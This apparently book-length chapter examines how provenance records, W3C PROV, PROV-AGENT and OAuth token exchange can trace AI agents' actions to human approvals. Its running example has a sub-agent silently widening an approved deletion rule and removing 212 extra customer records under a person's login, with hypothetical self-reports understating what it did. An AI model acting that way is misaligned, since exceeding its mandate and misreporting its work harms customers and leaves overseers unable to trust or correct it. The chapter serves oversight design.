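*Provenance Management in Curated Databases* (Buneman, Chapman and Cheney, 2006) describes a biologist who keeps a small database of proteins related to heart disease. She copies some records from one public database and publication details from another, renames a field and fixes a wrong reference number. A year later she finds two entries that conflict. She can't remember where the odd one came from, and the public databases have changed since. She may have to throw the data away or spend hours tracking down the right values.

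One solution is an editing program that records every insertion, deletion, copy and paste in a separate table. Each row has a transaction number, a letter for the type of action, the location of the affected data and, for a copy, the source's location. The row "124, C, T/c2, S1/a2" means that in transaction 124 the user copied item a2 from database S1 to position c2 in her own database T.

In its simplest version, this record-keeping made each update take up to 28% longer. The records can be shortened by listing a copied item once instead of listing all its parts, and by recording only the net effect of each transaction. These two changes typically brought the added time below 5–10% and reduced storage by a factor of five to seven. In the paper's small example, they shorten the record of ten editing actions from 16 lines to seven.

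The second saving loses information that could matter for oversight. If a curator pastes a value from one source, then replaces it with a value from another before saving, only the final choice stays on record. That is usually fine for a protein database, but someone reviewing an agent's work may need to know which choice was rejected.

The design also assumes that every change to the database goes through the recording editor, which an agent with direct access could bypass. The main table has no column for the user. Buneman and colleagues suggest keeping user identity in another table, linked by the transaction number. If an agent worked under Dana's login, that table would attribute the agent's changes to Dana, as the database log would.

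### Manual and automatic labels

Some curated databases label each entry by how it got there. In the Gene Ontology, a public resource on what genes do, each annotation describes the function of one gene and includes a code for the evidence behind it. The *Guide to GO evidence codes* sorts these codes into six groups, from experiments to automatically generated annotations. The code for the automatic group is IEA, short for "inferred from electronic annotation". Curators don't review IEA annotations one by one, although the methods behind them usually go through quality checks. Users generally can't trace these annotations to a particular experiment.

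People still contribute to IEA annotations. In the most comprehensive method, a curator links a function to a pattern shared by a family of related proteins. A program then assigns the function to every protein that matches the pattern well enough. So a person chooses the rule and a program applies it, as with the 1,028 email matches at E7.

In *Electronically curated flag*, a discussion on the Gene Ontology wiki, a curator pointed out that IEA describes how an annotation was made, while the other codes describe the evidence for it. A program and a curator who both compare gene sequences use the same kind of evidence, but the program's annotation gets IEA, which doesn't record what that evidence was. She proposed a separate flag to mark annotations as manual or electronic. A colleague replied that combined codes would hold the same information. For example, "IEA-ISM" would mean an unreviewed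 inference from a model of a gene's sequence. They disagreed about the file format, but either solution would record both the evidence and how the annotation was made. The five fields for each step of an agent's task have the same purpose, and recording all of that information matters more than whether it is stored in five columns or in one column with detailed codes.

The combined codes would belong to the Evidence and Conclusion Ontology, a shared vocabulary for types of evidence, which separates manual assertions from automatic ones. ZFIN's *evidence used in automatic assertion*, a zebrafish database's copy of one entry, gives IEA as a synonym. The manual terms include "curator inference used in manual assertion", which Gene Ontology's *Inferred by Curator (IC)* illustrates with the gene CUP9. One annotation, based on a mutant, is that the gene reduces the activity of other genes. Another,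 based on a direct laboratory test, is that its product binds to particular stretches of DNA. From these, a curator inferred a third, that it regulates genes by binding to DNA. The entry lists both earlier annotations as the basis for the third, so it works like why-provenance for a person's reasoning.

Gene Ontology's *March 2026 GO Release (2026-03-25) Now Available* (2026) lists 8,883,119 annotations covering 1,703,116 gene products in 5,557 species, but its headline figures don't divide them by evidence code, so they don't show what share is manual. Even an exact share would need careful interpretation, because "manual" covers several kinds of work. The largest source of manually reviewed annotations is a project that models where in a family tree of genes a function appeared or disappeared. One judgement about a branch can determine annotations for many genes below it.

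"Manual" therefore means at most that a person exercised judgement somewhere between the evidence and the annotation. There may have been no experiment, since a curator's inference also counts, and the person may have looked at the gene only briefly or been wrong. A person may also have chosen the rule behind an "automatic" annotation. If the company had labelled its deletions this way, all 1,240 would count as automatic, because nobody reviewed any of them individually. The label would not separate the 1,028 that followed Dana's rule from the 212 that didn't.

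### Authority

The token method distinguishes them, but only by which rule was used. The expression e·r7·r9 traces the deletion of Maria's old record to two rows of data and a matching rule. It doesn't show whether Dana was entitled to approve the rule, or whether Omar's permission still applied in November.

One fix is to add more tokens. If d stands for Dana's approval, the expression becomes d·e·r7·r9. If her approval later turns out to be invalid, the company can set d to 0 to find every deletion that depended on it. Bourhis and colleagues propose something close to this for access control. Each row and each command starts with access credentials, and the algebra determines which credentials apply to every row of the result. But the calculation takes the starting credentials as given and can't test them. Information about who is responsible for what has to come from elsewhere, such as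 records in the W3C PROV format that scientific workflow systems use.

If Dana had moved to another department in October and lost the right to change customer records, but nobody had closed her database account, all 1,240 expressions would be the same.

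## How scientific workflows record who was responsible

A scientific workflow is a chain of computing steps that turns raw data into a result, often on several machines and over days or weeks. Anyone who relies on the result may want to know who ran the workflow, with what settings and on whose behalf. Many workflow systems record this in PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). PROV has a built-in way to represent people, whereas a lineage expression such as e·r7·r9 includes Dana only if someone creates a token for her.

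### The parts of a PROV record

W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013) defines three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, a car or an idea. An activity happens over a period of time and acts on or with entities. An agent bears some form of responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. The term "agent" therefore covers much more in PROV than AI agents. Dana, sub-agent B and their company would all qualify, and W3C gives a grammar checker as an example.

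Three relations connect activities and entities. Usage means that an activity began using an entity, and generation means that it finished producing one. Derivation links an entity to an earlier one that affected it. An activity can use one entity and produce another without the second deriving from the first. If a painter mixes paint but never puts it on the canvas, the activity used the paint, but the painting doesn't derive from it. PROV has no test for derivation, so whoever writes the record has to judge. A fourth relation, invalidation, marks the start of an entity's destruction or expiry, and a record of deletions needs it.

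Responsibility has its own relations:

- Attribution ascribes an entity to an agent, as with a blog post and its author. It is useful when the activity behind the entity is unknown or irrelevant.
- Association gives an agent a role in an activity. It can also include a plan, which is an entity that represents the steps the agent intended.
- Delegation means that one agent acts for another, which keeps some responsibility for the outcome. In W3C's example, a student publishes a web page about a university department. It may not matter which student did it, but it may matter a great deal that the department told the student to.

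A bundle is a named set of PROV statements. It counts as an entity, so it can have an author and a date of its own.

### The clean-up in PROV notation

PROV has a notation for people to read, in which steps E2 to E7 could look like this:

```
agent(dana,   [prov:type='prov:Person'])
agent(agentA, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])
agent(agentB, [prov:type='prov:SoftwareAgent'])

// E2: Dana asks for the clean-up
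activity(asking)
entity(request)
wasAssociatedWith(asking, dana, -)
wasGeneratedBy(request, asking, -)

// E3: agent A proposes a plan
activity(planning)
entity(plan, [prov:type='prov:Plan', ex:match="email"])
used(planning, request, -)
wasAssociatedWith(planning, agentA, -)
wasGeneratedBy(plan, planning, -)

// E4: Dana approves the plan
activity(approving)
entity(approval)
used(approving, plan, -)
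wasAssociatedWith(approving, dana, -, [prov:role="approver"])
wasGeneratedBy(approval, approving, -)

// E5: agent A passes the scripting to sub-agent B
activity(handover)
entity(instruction)
wasStartedBy(handover, approval, approving, -)
used(handover, plan, -)
wasAssociatedWith(handover, agentA, -)
wasGeneratedBy(instruction, handover, -)

// E6: sub-agent B writes a script with a wider rule
activity(scripting)
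entity(script, [prov:type='prov:Plan',
                ex:match="email, or surname and postcode"])
used(scripting, instruction, -)
wasAssociatedWith(scripting, agentB, -)
wasGeneratedBy(script, scripting, -)
wasDerivedFrom(script, plan)

// E7: the script deletes records under Dana's credentials
activity(deletion)
wasAssociatedWith(deletion, dana, plan, [prov:role="loggedInUser"])
wasAssociatedWith(deletion, agentB, script)
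actedOnBehalfOf(agentB, agentA, deletion)
actedOnBehalfOf(agentA, dana, deletion)
wasInvalidatedBy(r7,  deletion, 2026-11-12T14:32:07)
wasInvalidatedBy(r15, deletion, 2026-11-12T14:32:07)
```

A dash marks an optional item with no value. In the delegation lines, the delegate comes first, so B acted for A, and A acted for Dana. The attributes that begin with "ex:" are the company's own and have no meaning in PROV.

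The two associations at E7 show the overreach. One activity can have several associations, and W3C defines the plan in each as the one the agent intended or relied on. Dana's association with the deletion contains the plan she approved, and B's contains the script. Because the approved plan and the script each include their matching rule, a reviewer can see that the rules differ without reading the conversations. W3C lists checking what happened against the plan as one reason to record plans.

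The role "loggedInUser" also comes from W3C's examples. In one, a programmer is logged in but works for a researcher, who works for a funder. In E7, the role keeps the use of Dana's account separate from her choice of matching rule. The database log could not separate the two.

The company's software could hide this problem by copying the current plan's identifier into every association, which would be an easy shortcut for a programmer to take. B's line in the block would then read `wasAssociatedWith(deletion, agentB, plan)`. B would be recorded as having relied on the plan Dana approved, and all 1,240 deletions would look as if she had agreed to them.

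The last two lines, for Maria's duplicate (r7) and Ruth's record (r15), also need work because they differ only in the record number. The company could state in each line which rule matched the record, or it could record the email deletions and the wider deletions as two activities with different plans. Either way, the script has to track which rule matched which record, as it would for the token calculation.

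### What the standard leaves open

PROV has types for people, organisations and software, but stating an agent's type is optional. Without the brackets in the first three lines, the block would still be valid, and "agentB" could be a contractor in another office. An association doesn't have to name an agent either. W3C gives an example in which the record contains only an activity and the plan behind it, and the reader has to assume that some agent existed. The following record would be valid as well:

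```
agent(dana)
activity(deletion)
wasAssociatedWith(deletion, dana, -)
wasInvalidatedBy(r15, deletion, -)
```

This has about as much information as the database log. PROV supplies only a vocabulary, so a company that wants an oversight trail has to set its own minimum for what the record must contain.

W3C illustrates delegation with a student who acts for a supervisor, who acts for a department chair, who acts for the university. All of them are responsible in some way, but W3C writes that "we do not say explicitly who bears responsibility and to what degree". Likewise, the two delegation lines in the clean-up show that B, A and Dana each have some responsibility for deleting Ruth's record, but not how much each has.

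The definition is also loose about how a delegation begins. An agent can receive authority from another agent or assign it to itself, and the relation covers both formal contracts and help offered on an agent's own initiative. So `actedOnBehalfOf(agentB, dana)` could be correct even if Dana had never heard of agent B. Access tokens are stricter about how a delegation begins, and a server can check them before it accepts a request.

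Approval is harder to express, because PROV has no relation for it. In the block, `approving` is an activity like any other, and only its name and Dana's role show what it was. The line `wasStartedBy(handover, approval, approving, -)` means that the approval set off the handover. W3C's examples of this relation are a bang that starts a foot race and a driver who fills the tank after noticing low fuel. The relation records a cause, but not whether the approval permitted the handover or which later actions the approval covered. Omar's standing permission from E1 is hard to express for the same reason. The company could record it as an entity that the deletion "used", but PROV uses the same relation for reading a file.

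The standard uses W3C's own publishing process as an example. The first version of a document needs a "transition request" approved by the W3C director, and W3C describes a record it could keep so that auditors could check that staff had followed the process. Auditors could do this because the publication policy is written down and they know which requests to look for. Nobody has written such a policy for a one-off task like Dana's, so the record would have to show what each approval covered.

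Bundles also show whose account a record is. In W3C's example, Bob saw one report being created and Alice saw a second report that derived from it. Each writes a bundle, and a third party can merge the two while keeping a record of who wrote each. The company could put B's statements in one bundle and its own logging software's statements in another. If B's bundle stated that B had followed the approved plan, a reviewer would know this was B's account of itself. That matters because, according to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, many tools leave writing and reconciling the record to the agents' discretion, and agents rarely finish the job. The survey adds that a provenance graph doesn't guarantee that the recorded steps are the ones that ran.

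### Recording a scientist's changes during a run

People often intervene while a workflow is running. Souza, Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Track of User Steering Actions in Dynamic Workflows*, built a tool to record these interventions. They found several systems that let scientists change a running simulation, but none that logged the changes.

The main case came from the oil and gas industry, where engineers simulate how sediment in water settles. The simulation has more than 70 settings and can run for weeks, and a bad setting can use up the computer's memory and crash it. The scientist in charge watches the intermediate results and adjusts the settings during the run, which the field calls steering. After many adjustments, she may forget what she changed or when, and colleagues who see a sudden jump in the results can't tell whether the physics or one of her adjustments caused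 it.

The tool works in four steps:

1. The scientist enters a command with the new values.
2. The tool writes them to a settings file.
3. The simulation checks this file at the start of every time step. If the file has changed, the simulation loads the new settings and calls the recorder.
4. The recorder stores the old value, the new value, the user, the time, the current step and the tasks that were running.

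The scientist can add a note about her reasons for a change, but doesn't have to. The database follows PROV, but also records each change as a "parameter tuning" and links it to a person through a relation called `WasSteeredBy`. It treats the new value as a revision of the old one.

In a small test, a user the paper calls Bob made six changes in ten hours. At time step 1755, for example, he cut the maximum number of solver iterations from 500 to 300. The average time per step fell from 12.7 seconds over the ten steps before the change to 9.6 seconds over the ten steps after it. A colleague could query the database for both the change and its apparent effect.

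A larger test ran on 480 processor cores for about 17 days. Souza and colleagues estimate, based on its speed before the scientist's changes, that it would have taken 27 days without them. The changes saved the time, and the logging only made the saving visible. For an oversight trail, the logging overhead is the more useful result. Recording provenance took 0.3% of the computing time, checking the settings file took 0.03%, and recording the scientist's changes took 2.44 seconds out of about 1.4 million. Reading extra data from the result files so that she could monitor the run added another 1.49%.

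The overhead was low partly because each time step takes many seconds and the recorder runs on a separate machine, so the simulation doesn't wait for it. The figures come from one application and may not apply to software that does thousands of small operations per second. Recording human decisions would still add little overhead there, because people make few decisions compared with the number of steps a computer takes. Dana, for example, approved one plan for 1,240 deletions, so recording her approval would hardly slow the system down.

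The change at E6 closely resembles one of Bob's. The setting is the matching rule, which changed from "email" to "email, or surname and postcode". A recorder of this kind would have produced a line that someone could have read before the script ran. But the 2019 design would not work here unchanged, for two reasons. `WasSteeredBy` links a change to a person, because the designers assumed that only people would steer. The design also relied on every change passing through one settings file, where the recorder could catch it, whereas B wrote its rule straight into new code.

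### AI agents in the graph

By 2025, AI agents had started to steer workflows as well, and *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extended PROV to cover these agents. Some software for building agents already stored prompts and responses, but usually apart from the rest of the workflow's records, so nobody could trace a model's output to its effects.

PROV-AGENT puts both in one graph. Its main classes are:

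| Class | Kind in PROV | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| AIAgent | Agent | The AI agent; so far, only its identifier and name |
| AgentTool | Activity | One execution of a tool, with its inputs and outputs |
| AIModelInvocation | Activity | One call to a model, linked to the model's name, provider and settings |
| Prompt | Entity | What the software sent to the model |
| ResponseData | Entity | What the model returned, attributed to the AI agent |
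| Campaign, Workflow, Task | Activity | The ordinary structure of the scientific work |

A tool execution is associated with the AI agent and "informed by" one or more model calls. To record this, a programmer adds one line above each tool's code and routes model calls through a small wrapper. The terms come from the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools and data.

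The test case is a metal 3D printer at Oak Ridge. Sensors collect data as the printer builds each layer. A physics model on a supercomputer then predicts the results of different choices for the next layers, and another program scores the options. An AI agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o picks one based on the scores, its earlier decisions and guidance from users. A print can have thousands of layers, and each decision influences the next, so one wrong choice can affect every later layer.

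Souza and colleagues want the graph to answer four questions:

- What input data led an agent to a particular decision?
- How did the decision influence the rest of the workflow?
- Which later outputs did a particular agent interaction affect?
- Where did wrong data come from, and through which decisions and tasks did it spread?

Software answers these questions by following the relations. If the agent's choice for layer 2 looks odd, a query traces the decision back to the tool execution that generated it, then to the model call and its prompt and response. Another query traces forward from the layer 2 decision to the decisions that used it, up to the last layer, to find what the choice may have affected.

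The evaluation, which the paper describes as preliminary, consists of five such queries. The live link between the sensors and the simulation was still under development, so the team ran the queries on a workflow that mimics the printing process. The demonstration shows that software can build and search the graph. The paper doesn't measure how often a query finds the true source of an error, how much the recording slows the work or whether engineers do better with the graph than with ordinary logs. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* treats PROV-AGENT as one concrete step, but asks for a record that would cover any model whose output changes a workflow. That record would include the rule that turned the output into an action, and that rule is what went wrong in Dana's case.

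### A person's approval in the middle of a run

None of the four questions is about a person. PROV-AGENT does include people and organisations, but it links them to a campaign, which is the work as a whole.

Suppose that at layer 40 the agent proposes slowing the printer down, and an engineer, Lena, looks at the scores and approves. The campaign already has her name on it, so its record would not change if she approved this proposal and rejected the one for layer 41.

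Lena's answer might also appear in a prompt, since the agent's context includes guidance from users. A reviewer reading the prompt for layer 41 would then find the word "approved". But a prompt is a single block of text that can mix the user's words with sensor data and the agent's earlier output, so a program searching for human approvals would have trouble telling Lena's "approved" from the agent's report that she had approved.

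The 2019 class for parameter tuning seems more promising, and a laboratory could use it with PROV-AGENT. The class builds on an earlier model of human steering, which the PROV-AGENT paper describes as "orthogonal", meaning that it defines complementary concepts. The class would work well if Lena had changed the speed herself, but an approval leaves the agent's value unchanged, so there is no old and new value to record. The 2019 definition of steering also includes monitoring, but a monitoring entry would show that Lena looked at the proposal, not that she committed to it.

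The remaining option is to record Lena's approval in plain PROV, as a separate activity associated with her as a person. The tool execution for layer 40 could then use the resulting approval entity. Because PROV-AGENT extends PROV, it can represent an approval in the middle of a run this way, but only if the laboratory adds a class and a convention that the paper doesn't supply. A second laboratory would probably add different ones, and software written to find approvals in one laboratory's records would miss them in the other's.

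Dana's approval would be recorded no better. Her "yes" at E4 would be part of a prompt to agent A, and B's prompts might not contain it. A query for the people behind E7 would return Dana, through the campaign, for both Maria's old record and Ruth's.

Later papers describe the same gap. *Human–AI Interactions as First-Class Data* (2026) places PROV-AGENT among systems that organise their records around model calls or agent actions, and so leave out the user's situation and assessment. *LLMography* (2026), which derives measures of oversight from conversations with language models, points out that general provenance models don't specify how to record accepted suggestions, rejected alternatives or human validation. At least one system, F(AI)2R, has tried to fill the gap. It is mentioned in *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) and records human and AI contributions with explicit verification states,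 so a reader can tell whether someone has checked an item.

### What influenced a step and what justified it

Even a complete record of Lena's or Dana's approval would not show that B's script departed from the approved plan. PROV can record that the script was derived from the plan, but that record would be the same if the script had followed the plan faithfully.

In their survey of agent traces, Wang and colleagues propose nine relations and compare them with PROV. Three (use, generate and derive) keep their PROV meaning, and four are stricter versions of PROV relations. The other two, support and contradict, have no counterpart because PROV records how things came about and doesn't compare their contents.

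An item supports a claim or a step if its content, assuming it is true, gives enough reason to accept the claim or the condition that the step depends on. Whoever applies this test has to decide in advance how much reason is enough. An item can count as support even if the agent never read it. Two items contradict each other if they can't both be true.

There are different tests for whether an item influenced a step. A step depends on an item if, without the item, the step would have run with different inputs or behaved differently. An item triggers a step if the step would not have happened without it. Some systems use graphs of such dependencies to block actions before they run.

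To see the difference at E6, suppose B looked at a sample of 20 customers before it wrote the script. One appeared twice, with the same surname and postcode but two email addresses.

| Question | Relation | How to settle it | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did B have the sample when it wrote the script? | Use | Read the log | Yes |
| Would B have kept the email rule without the sample? | Depend on | Run B again without it | Probably |
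| Does the sample justify the wider rule? | Support | Compare the sample with the rule | No; one pair doesn't show that everyone with the same surname and postcode is one person |
| Does the wider rule conflict with the approved plan? | Contradict | Compare the rule with the plan | Yes; the plan allows email matches only |

PROV covers the first row, and PROV-AGENT adds detail to it. The last row would reveal the overreach. The PROV version of the clean-up included the two matching rules only because the company had added its own attributes, and someone still had to compare the rules and notice that they conflicted.

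Adding a new relation to the vocabulary doesn't solve this by itself. Wang and colleagues point out that logging can't capture whether one item supports or contradicts another, because a person or a model has to read both and judge. They therefore want each link in the graph to show whether the agent's software logged it, someone inferred it afterwards or the agent declared it. Dependence usually has to be inferred too, by rerunning the step with something removed. With a limited budget, they would keep logging at the level of steps and spend the rest on the ability to replay runs and a procedure for making these judgements, since recording every token a model produces would provide neither.

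Annotators can draw different but defensible graphs of the same run, for instance because they disagree on whether an item that was present but unnecessary counts as a dependency. A model may also give a different answer when a run is replayed, even if nothing has changed, so B would have to run many times, with and without the sample, to give much support to the "probably" in the table.

The origin labels also affect how far to trust an agent's explanation. One of the PROV-AGENT queries retrieves the reasoning behind the decision at layer 2 from the model's response. By the survey's classification, that reasoning is only declared. A model can cite a passage it didn't use, or act on a stored item it never mentions. If B had written "widening the rule to catch duplicates the user would want removed", the trail should include the sentence as B's stated reason, but a reviewer should not treat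 it as the established cause.

The same caution applies to claims about which agent was responsible. A log can show that B produced the script, but not that the outcome would have been different without B. Perhaps A told B at E5 to "catch the ones that email misses", and any sub-agent would have widened the rule. In that case, the company should fix the way A writes instructions, and replacing B would achieve little. To find out, it could run B again with an instruction that repeated the terms of Dana's approval.

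Wang and colleagues leave open whether to add two more relations to the nine in their survey. One would link an action to the policy that authorised it, and the other would record responsibility when agents delegate to each other. The survey omits both because existing work expresses them indirectly. Wang and colleagues would accept a tenth relation if it answered a question that no combination of the nine can answer.

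The proposed authorisation relation would not show which human decision covers a particular deletion. Like a single "authorised by" field, it would point to Omar's rule for every deletion. The graph would need a separate relation between an action and the decision behind it.

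## Whose name is on an action

The database log lists E7 as Dana's act because sub-agent B's script logged in with her credentials. PostgreSQL records the account that opened the connection, but not whether a person or a program supplied the password. This is impersonation, in which the agent uses the person's credentials and the log shows only the person. Under delegation, the agent has its own identity and acts for the person, so the log can show both.

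*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the internet standard for the distinction. An impersonator has all of someone's rights within a defined context and is indistinguishable from that person there. The rights can be limited to a period of time or a single use. Other parts of the identity system may know about the impersonation, but they don't have to.

B used Dana's existing login, so there was no credential request to log. If the company's login server had instead issued B a temporary credential in Dana's name, the server could have logged the request, and an investigator could have matched that entry with the deletion.

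### A token with three names

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used framework that gives a program limited access to a service without the user's password. An authorization server issues an access token, which the program presents with each request. Many tokens are signed lists of named fields called claims.

Token exchange lets a program trade one token for another. In Dana's clean-up, it could work like this:

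1. Agent A sends the authorization server two tokens. The subject token identifies Dana, for whom A is making the request, and the actor token identifies A.
2. The server validates both and applies the company's policy. Dana's token may contain a `may_act` claim, which identifies a party allowed to act for her.
3. The server issues a token with Dana as the subject and A as the actor. A passes it to B at E5.
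4. B sends this token back as the subject token, together with an actor token of its own, and asks for one that the customer system will accept.
5. The server issues the final token.

Decoded, the final token could contain:

```
{
  "iss":   "https://login.company.example",
  "aud":   "https://crm.company.example",
  "exp":   1794494100,
  "scope": "customers:read customers:delete",
  "sub":   "dana",
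  "act": {
    "sub": "sub-agent-b",
    "act": {
      "sub": "agent-a"
    }
  }
}
```

The first four claims are the issuer, the intended recipient, the expiry time (14:35 GMT on 12 November 2026) and the permitted operations. The `sub` claim identifies the subject, Dana. The outer `act` claim identifies the current actor, B, and each `act` claim nested inside it identifies the actor before, in this case A.

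Without the `act` claim, this would be an impersonation token, and the customer system would treat B as Dana. B could get only an impersonation token if it sent no actor token. Even when a program sends both tokens, the server's policy may be to issue one that identifies only the subject, so whether Dana's name appears alone can depend on a setting she has never seen.

Even so, a server has to check the request before it issues a token, which PROV's delegation relation doesn't require.

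### What the token leaves out

The token doesn't include Omar's name, because his standing permission is a setting in the agents' software. It doesn't include the terms of Dana's approval either. Its scope, `customers:delete`, covers all 1,240 deletions equally.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general weakness of OAuth scopes, which don't express the task a person gave the agent in ordinary language. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests adds structured details about a transaction, so a token could include "match on email only". But the customer system would receive a list of record numbers from B's script and would have no way to check which rule had produced it.

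Under the standard, the receiving system must base access decisions on the top-level claims and the current actor, and treat the nested names of earlier actors as information only. A token that has lost agent A's name therefore works as well as a complete one, so the company may not notice the loss until it investigates an incident.

The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Dana cancelled A's access a minute after E5, B's token could stay valid until it expired, unless the company had built a way to pass on the cancellation.

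In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) lists further gaps. The standard has no agreed way to mark an actor as an AI agent, so "sub-agent-b" could be an ordinary program. McGuinness proposes a `sub_profile` claim with values such as `ai_agent`. He also requires an issuer for each actor, since two companies might both have an "agent-a". He separates the actor from the `client_id`, which identifies the registered application, because one application can run many agents.

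An earlier actor's name may also just be copied from a previous token. McGuinness notes that the current issuer hasn't independently authenticated it. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Krishnan, Lopez and Addepalli, 2026) says the standard doesn't set common rules for preserving and checking the chain over several exchanges. The draft offers six formats, which differ in how much of the chain a recipient sees and whether the recipient can verify it. A companion proposal, *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026), adds a signed receipt at each step to record which issuer added each actor.

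### What the receiving system must log

A token usually expires within minutes or hours, so the chain survives only if someone writes it down. If the customer system checks the full token but logs only the `sub` claim, a later reader will see only Dana, just as with impersonation. To preserve the chain, the system has to log:

- the subject;
- the current actor and every earlier actor, each with its issuer;
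- the client, the scope and the result of the access check;
- the request as it arrived, with the time;
- an identifier that also appears in the agents' traces and in Dana's conversation with A.

For E7, the entry could look like this:

```
2026-11-12 14:32:07 GMT  DELETE customers  rows=1240  allowed
subject=dana  actor=sub-agent-b (ai_agent)  earlier=agent-a
issuer=login.company.example  client=data-assistant
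scope=customers:delete  trace=c81e
```

Dana and both agents have the same issuer here, so the log needs to list it only once. The trace identifier links to evidence the token lacks, such as Dana's approval. Surapani and colleagues would also log the instruction behind the action, the tool's inputs and outputs, and the state of the delegation chain at the time of the call.

A service should record the request it received, not the agent's account of it. Kuehlewind and Birkholz specify this in the IETF auditing architecture. If B reported deleting 1,028 records, the customer system's own entry would still show 1,240.

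Many companies put another program between the token and the data. The customer system might check B's token and then connect to PostgreSQL through one shared account. The database log would list neither Dana nor B. The customer system would have to pass the trace identifier to PostgreSQL, for instance in the application name, so an investigator could match the two logs.

### The attribution gap

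Surapani and colleagues use "attribution gap" for authenticated calls that nobody can trace to a task a person authorised. They consider such a call more dangerous than an unauthenticated one because it looks legitimate, with a valid credential and every formal check passed. In the similar case of E7, the log entry leads to a person but not to what she authorised, so a reader may not realise that anything is missing.

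They cite a survey in which only 28% of organisations could trace agent actions "to a human sponsor" across all environments. If the survey is representative, they write, about three-quarters of deployments lack the basis for accountability.

In a Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey, 28% of respondents said they could always trace an action "to a human or system". Respondents who could trace an action only to another program could also say yes, so the share who could always trace one to a person may be lower. The Alliance, an industry association, received 285 online responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells identity software, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

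Most of the rest, however, had some ability to trace. Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) reports that another 46% could do it in some environments, 9% couldn't do it at all and 16% were unsure. These answers suggest that tracing is unreliable in some environments rather than absent.

A second survey asked how agents identify themselves. Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, reports 228 responses from January 2026. Aembit, another identity company, paid for this one and also helped write the questions. Respondents could choose several answers:

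| Identity an agent acts under | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
| Its own dedicated identity | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |
| Unsure | 12% |

Only 32% said they could "very clearly" distinguish agents' actions from people's. 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's action to its context or initiator, though only 25% agreed strongly. Both surveys measured what staff believe about their systems, and neither tested whether they could trace an actual action. The results are good evidence that Dana's situation is common, but they only weakly support any exact percentage.

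### From names to a chain of intent

A complete list of names still doesn't show what each party passed on. Surapani and colleagues describe every tool call by a tuple, an ordered set of items. Filled in for E7, it would be:

| Item | Value at E7 |
|---|---|
| Chain of parties | Dana, agent A, sub-agent B |
| Operation | Delete |
| Target | Customer table |
| Arguments | 1,240 record numbers |
| Delegated scope | Duplicates that match on email address |
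| Time and session | 12 November, 14:32, during the clean-up |
| Provenance | Dana's request and approval, A's plan, B's script |

The overreach is a mismatch between the arguments and the delegated scope, and an access token has no standard place for a scope this specific. Surapani and colleagues offer the tuple as a shared vocabulary, so a company would still have to build software to fill it in.

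Besanson's SARC design uses "attribution-preserving trace trees", which adapt distributed tracing to agents, partly to prevent "attribution dilution" as work passes between them. Unlike nested `act` claims, which record a single line of actors, a tree can show several branches of work. Suppose A had asked B to write the script and another sub-agent, C, to test it. B's token would list B and A, and C's would list C and A. A tree would put both branches under Dana's request, so a reviewer could see that C had tested the script and what it had reported. For the tree to work as an attribution record, each entry would need to include the actor, the step that led to the entry and the authority under which the actor worked.

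The IETF draft follows the chain from the user's intent to execution. Its May version proposes four types of record, which fit the worked example as follows:

- Interaction records hold what people ask and approve, so E2 and E4 belong here.
- Delegation records hold who passed authority to whom, with the scope and any constraints. A's handover at E5 is one.
- Action records hold an event at the point where it took effect, such as the deletion at E7.
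- Authorization transition records hold changes in permissions, including grants, extra approvals and expiry. Omar's rule at E1 would start this series.

The change of rule at E6 does not clearly fit any of them, since B asked nobody and received no new permission. An auditor would have to infer the change. If the delegation record contained the constraint "match on email only" and an action record contained the script, the two would conflict. If A left the constraint out at E5, the auditor would have to go back to Dana's approval.

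The proposal is still an individual draft, meaning that no IETF group has adopted it. Kühlewind and Birkholz published the current revision on 7 September 2026, two months after the IETF declined the request for a session, and it expires on 11 March 2027 unless they renew it. It covers audits after the event but not real-time enforcement. The group that Kühlewind proposed would have standardised the records and how services pass the shared context along. Without such a standard, a chain that crosses several companies depends on private agreements between them.

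### Should an agent have its own identity?

Some researchers defend impersonation, at least for some systems. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) presents a web platform where scientists use AI agents to build and run workflows on shared computers. Every process in a scientist's workspace, including the agents, runs under the scientist's identity. At the start of each session, the platform creates a new credential for the job scheduler, limited to that user. A job carries the user's identity whether the user or an agent submitted it.

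The main benefit is a firm limit on what an agent can do. If a scientist can't read a colleague's data, neither can her agent. The scheduler already enforces these limits for people, so the facility doesn't have to modify it or create accounts for agents. There is also always a person to contact about a job. The platform monitors usage and prompts the user for approval before actions that change something. Thareja and colleagues tested it in several case studies, which they describe as observational. These show that the mechanisms work as designed, but not how well an investigator could separate a scientist's actions from an agent's.

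The platform offers several interchangeable coding agents, and the scheduler would list the scientist as a job's owner whether she or one of the agents submitted it. An investigator would need the platform's other records to tell which of them did.

Limiting an agent's privileges is also different from limiting its task. Dana was allowed to delete customers, so B stayed within her privileges at E7 while exceeding its mandate. Impersonation would have stopped B from reading the payroll if Dana couldn't read it, but it didn't protect the 212 customers.

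With separate identities, a company can give an agent less access than the person it works for has. B needed to read and delete customer records, but Dana may also be able to change prices and export reports. The company could also shut B out without locking Dana out, and anyone reading the log would see at once that a program had made the deletions.

But each identity needs an owner, a list of permissions and a removal date. Companies already struggle with this. Only 21% of respondents in the Cloud Security Alliance survey had a real-time register of their agents, and in Baron's survey a third didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed. If registration takes too much work, staff may run unregistered agents. Surapani and colleagues call these "shadow agents" and recommend making the approved route easier than the unapproved one.

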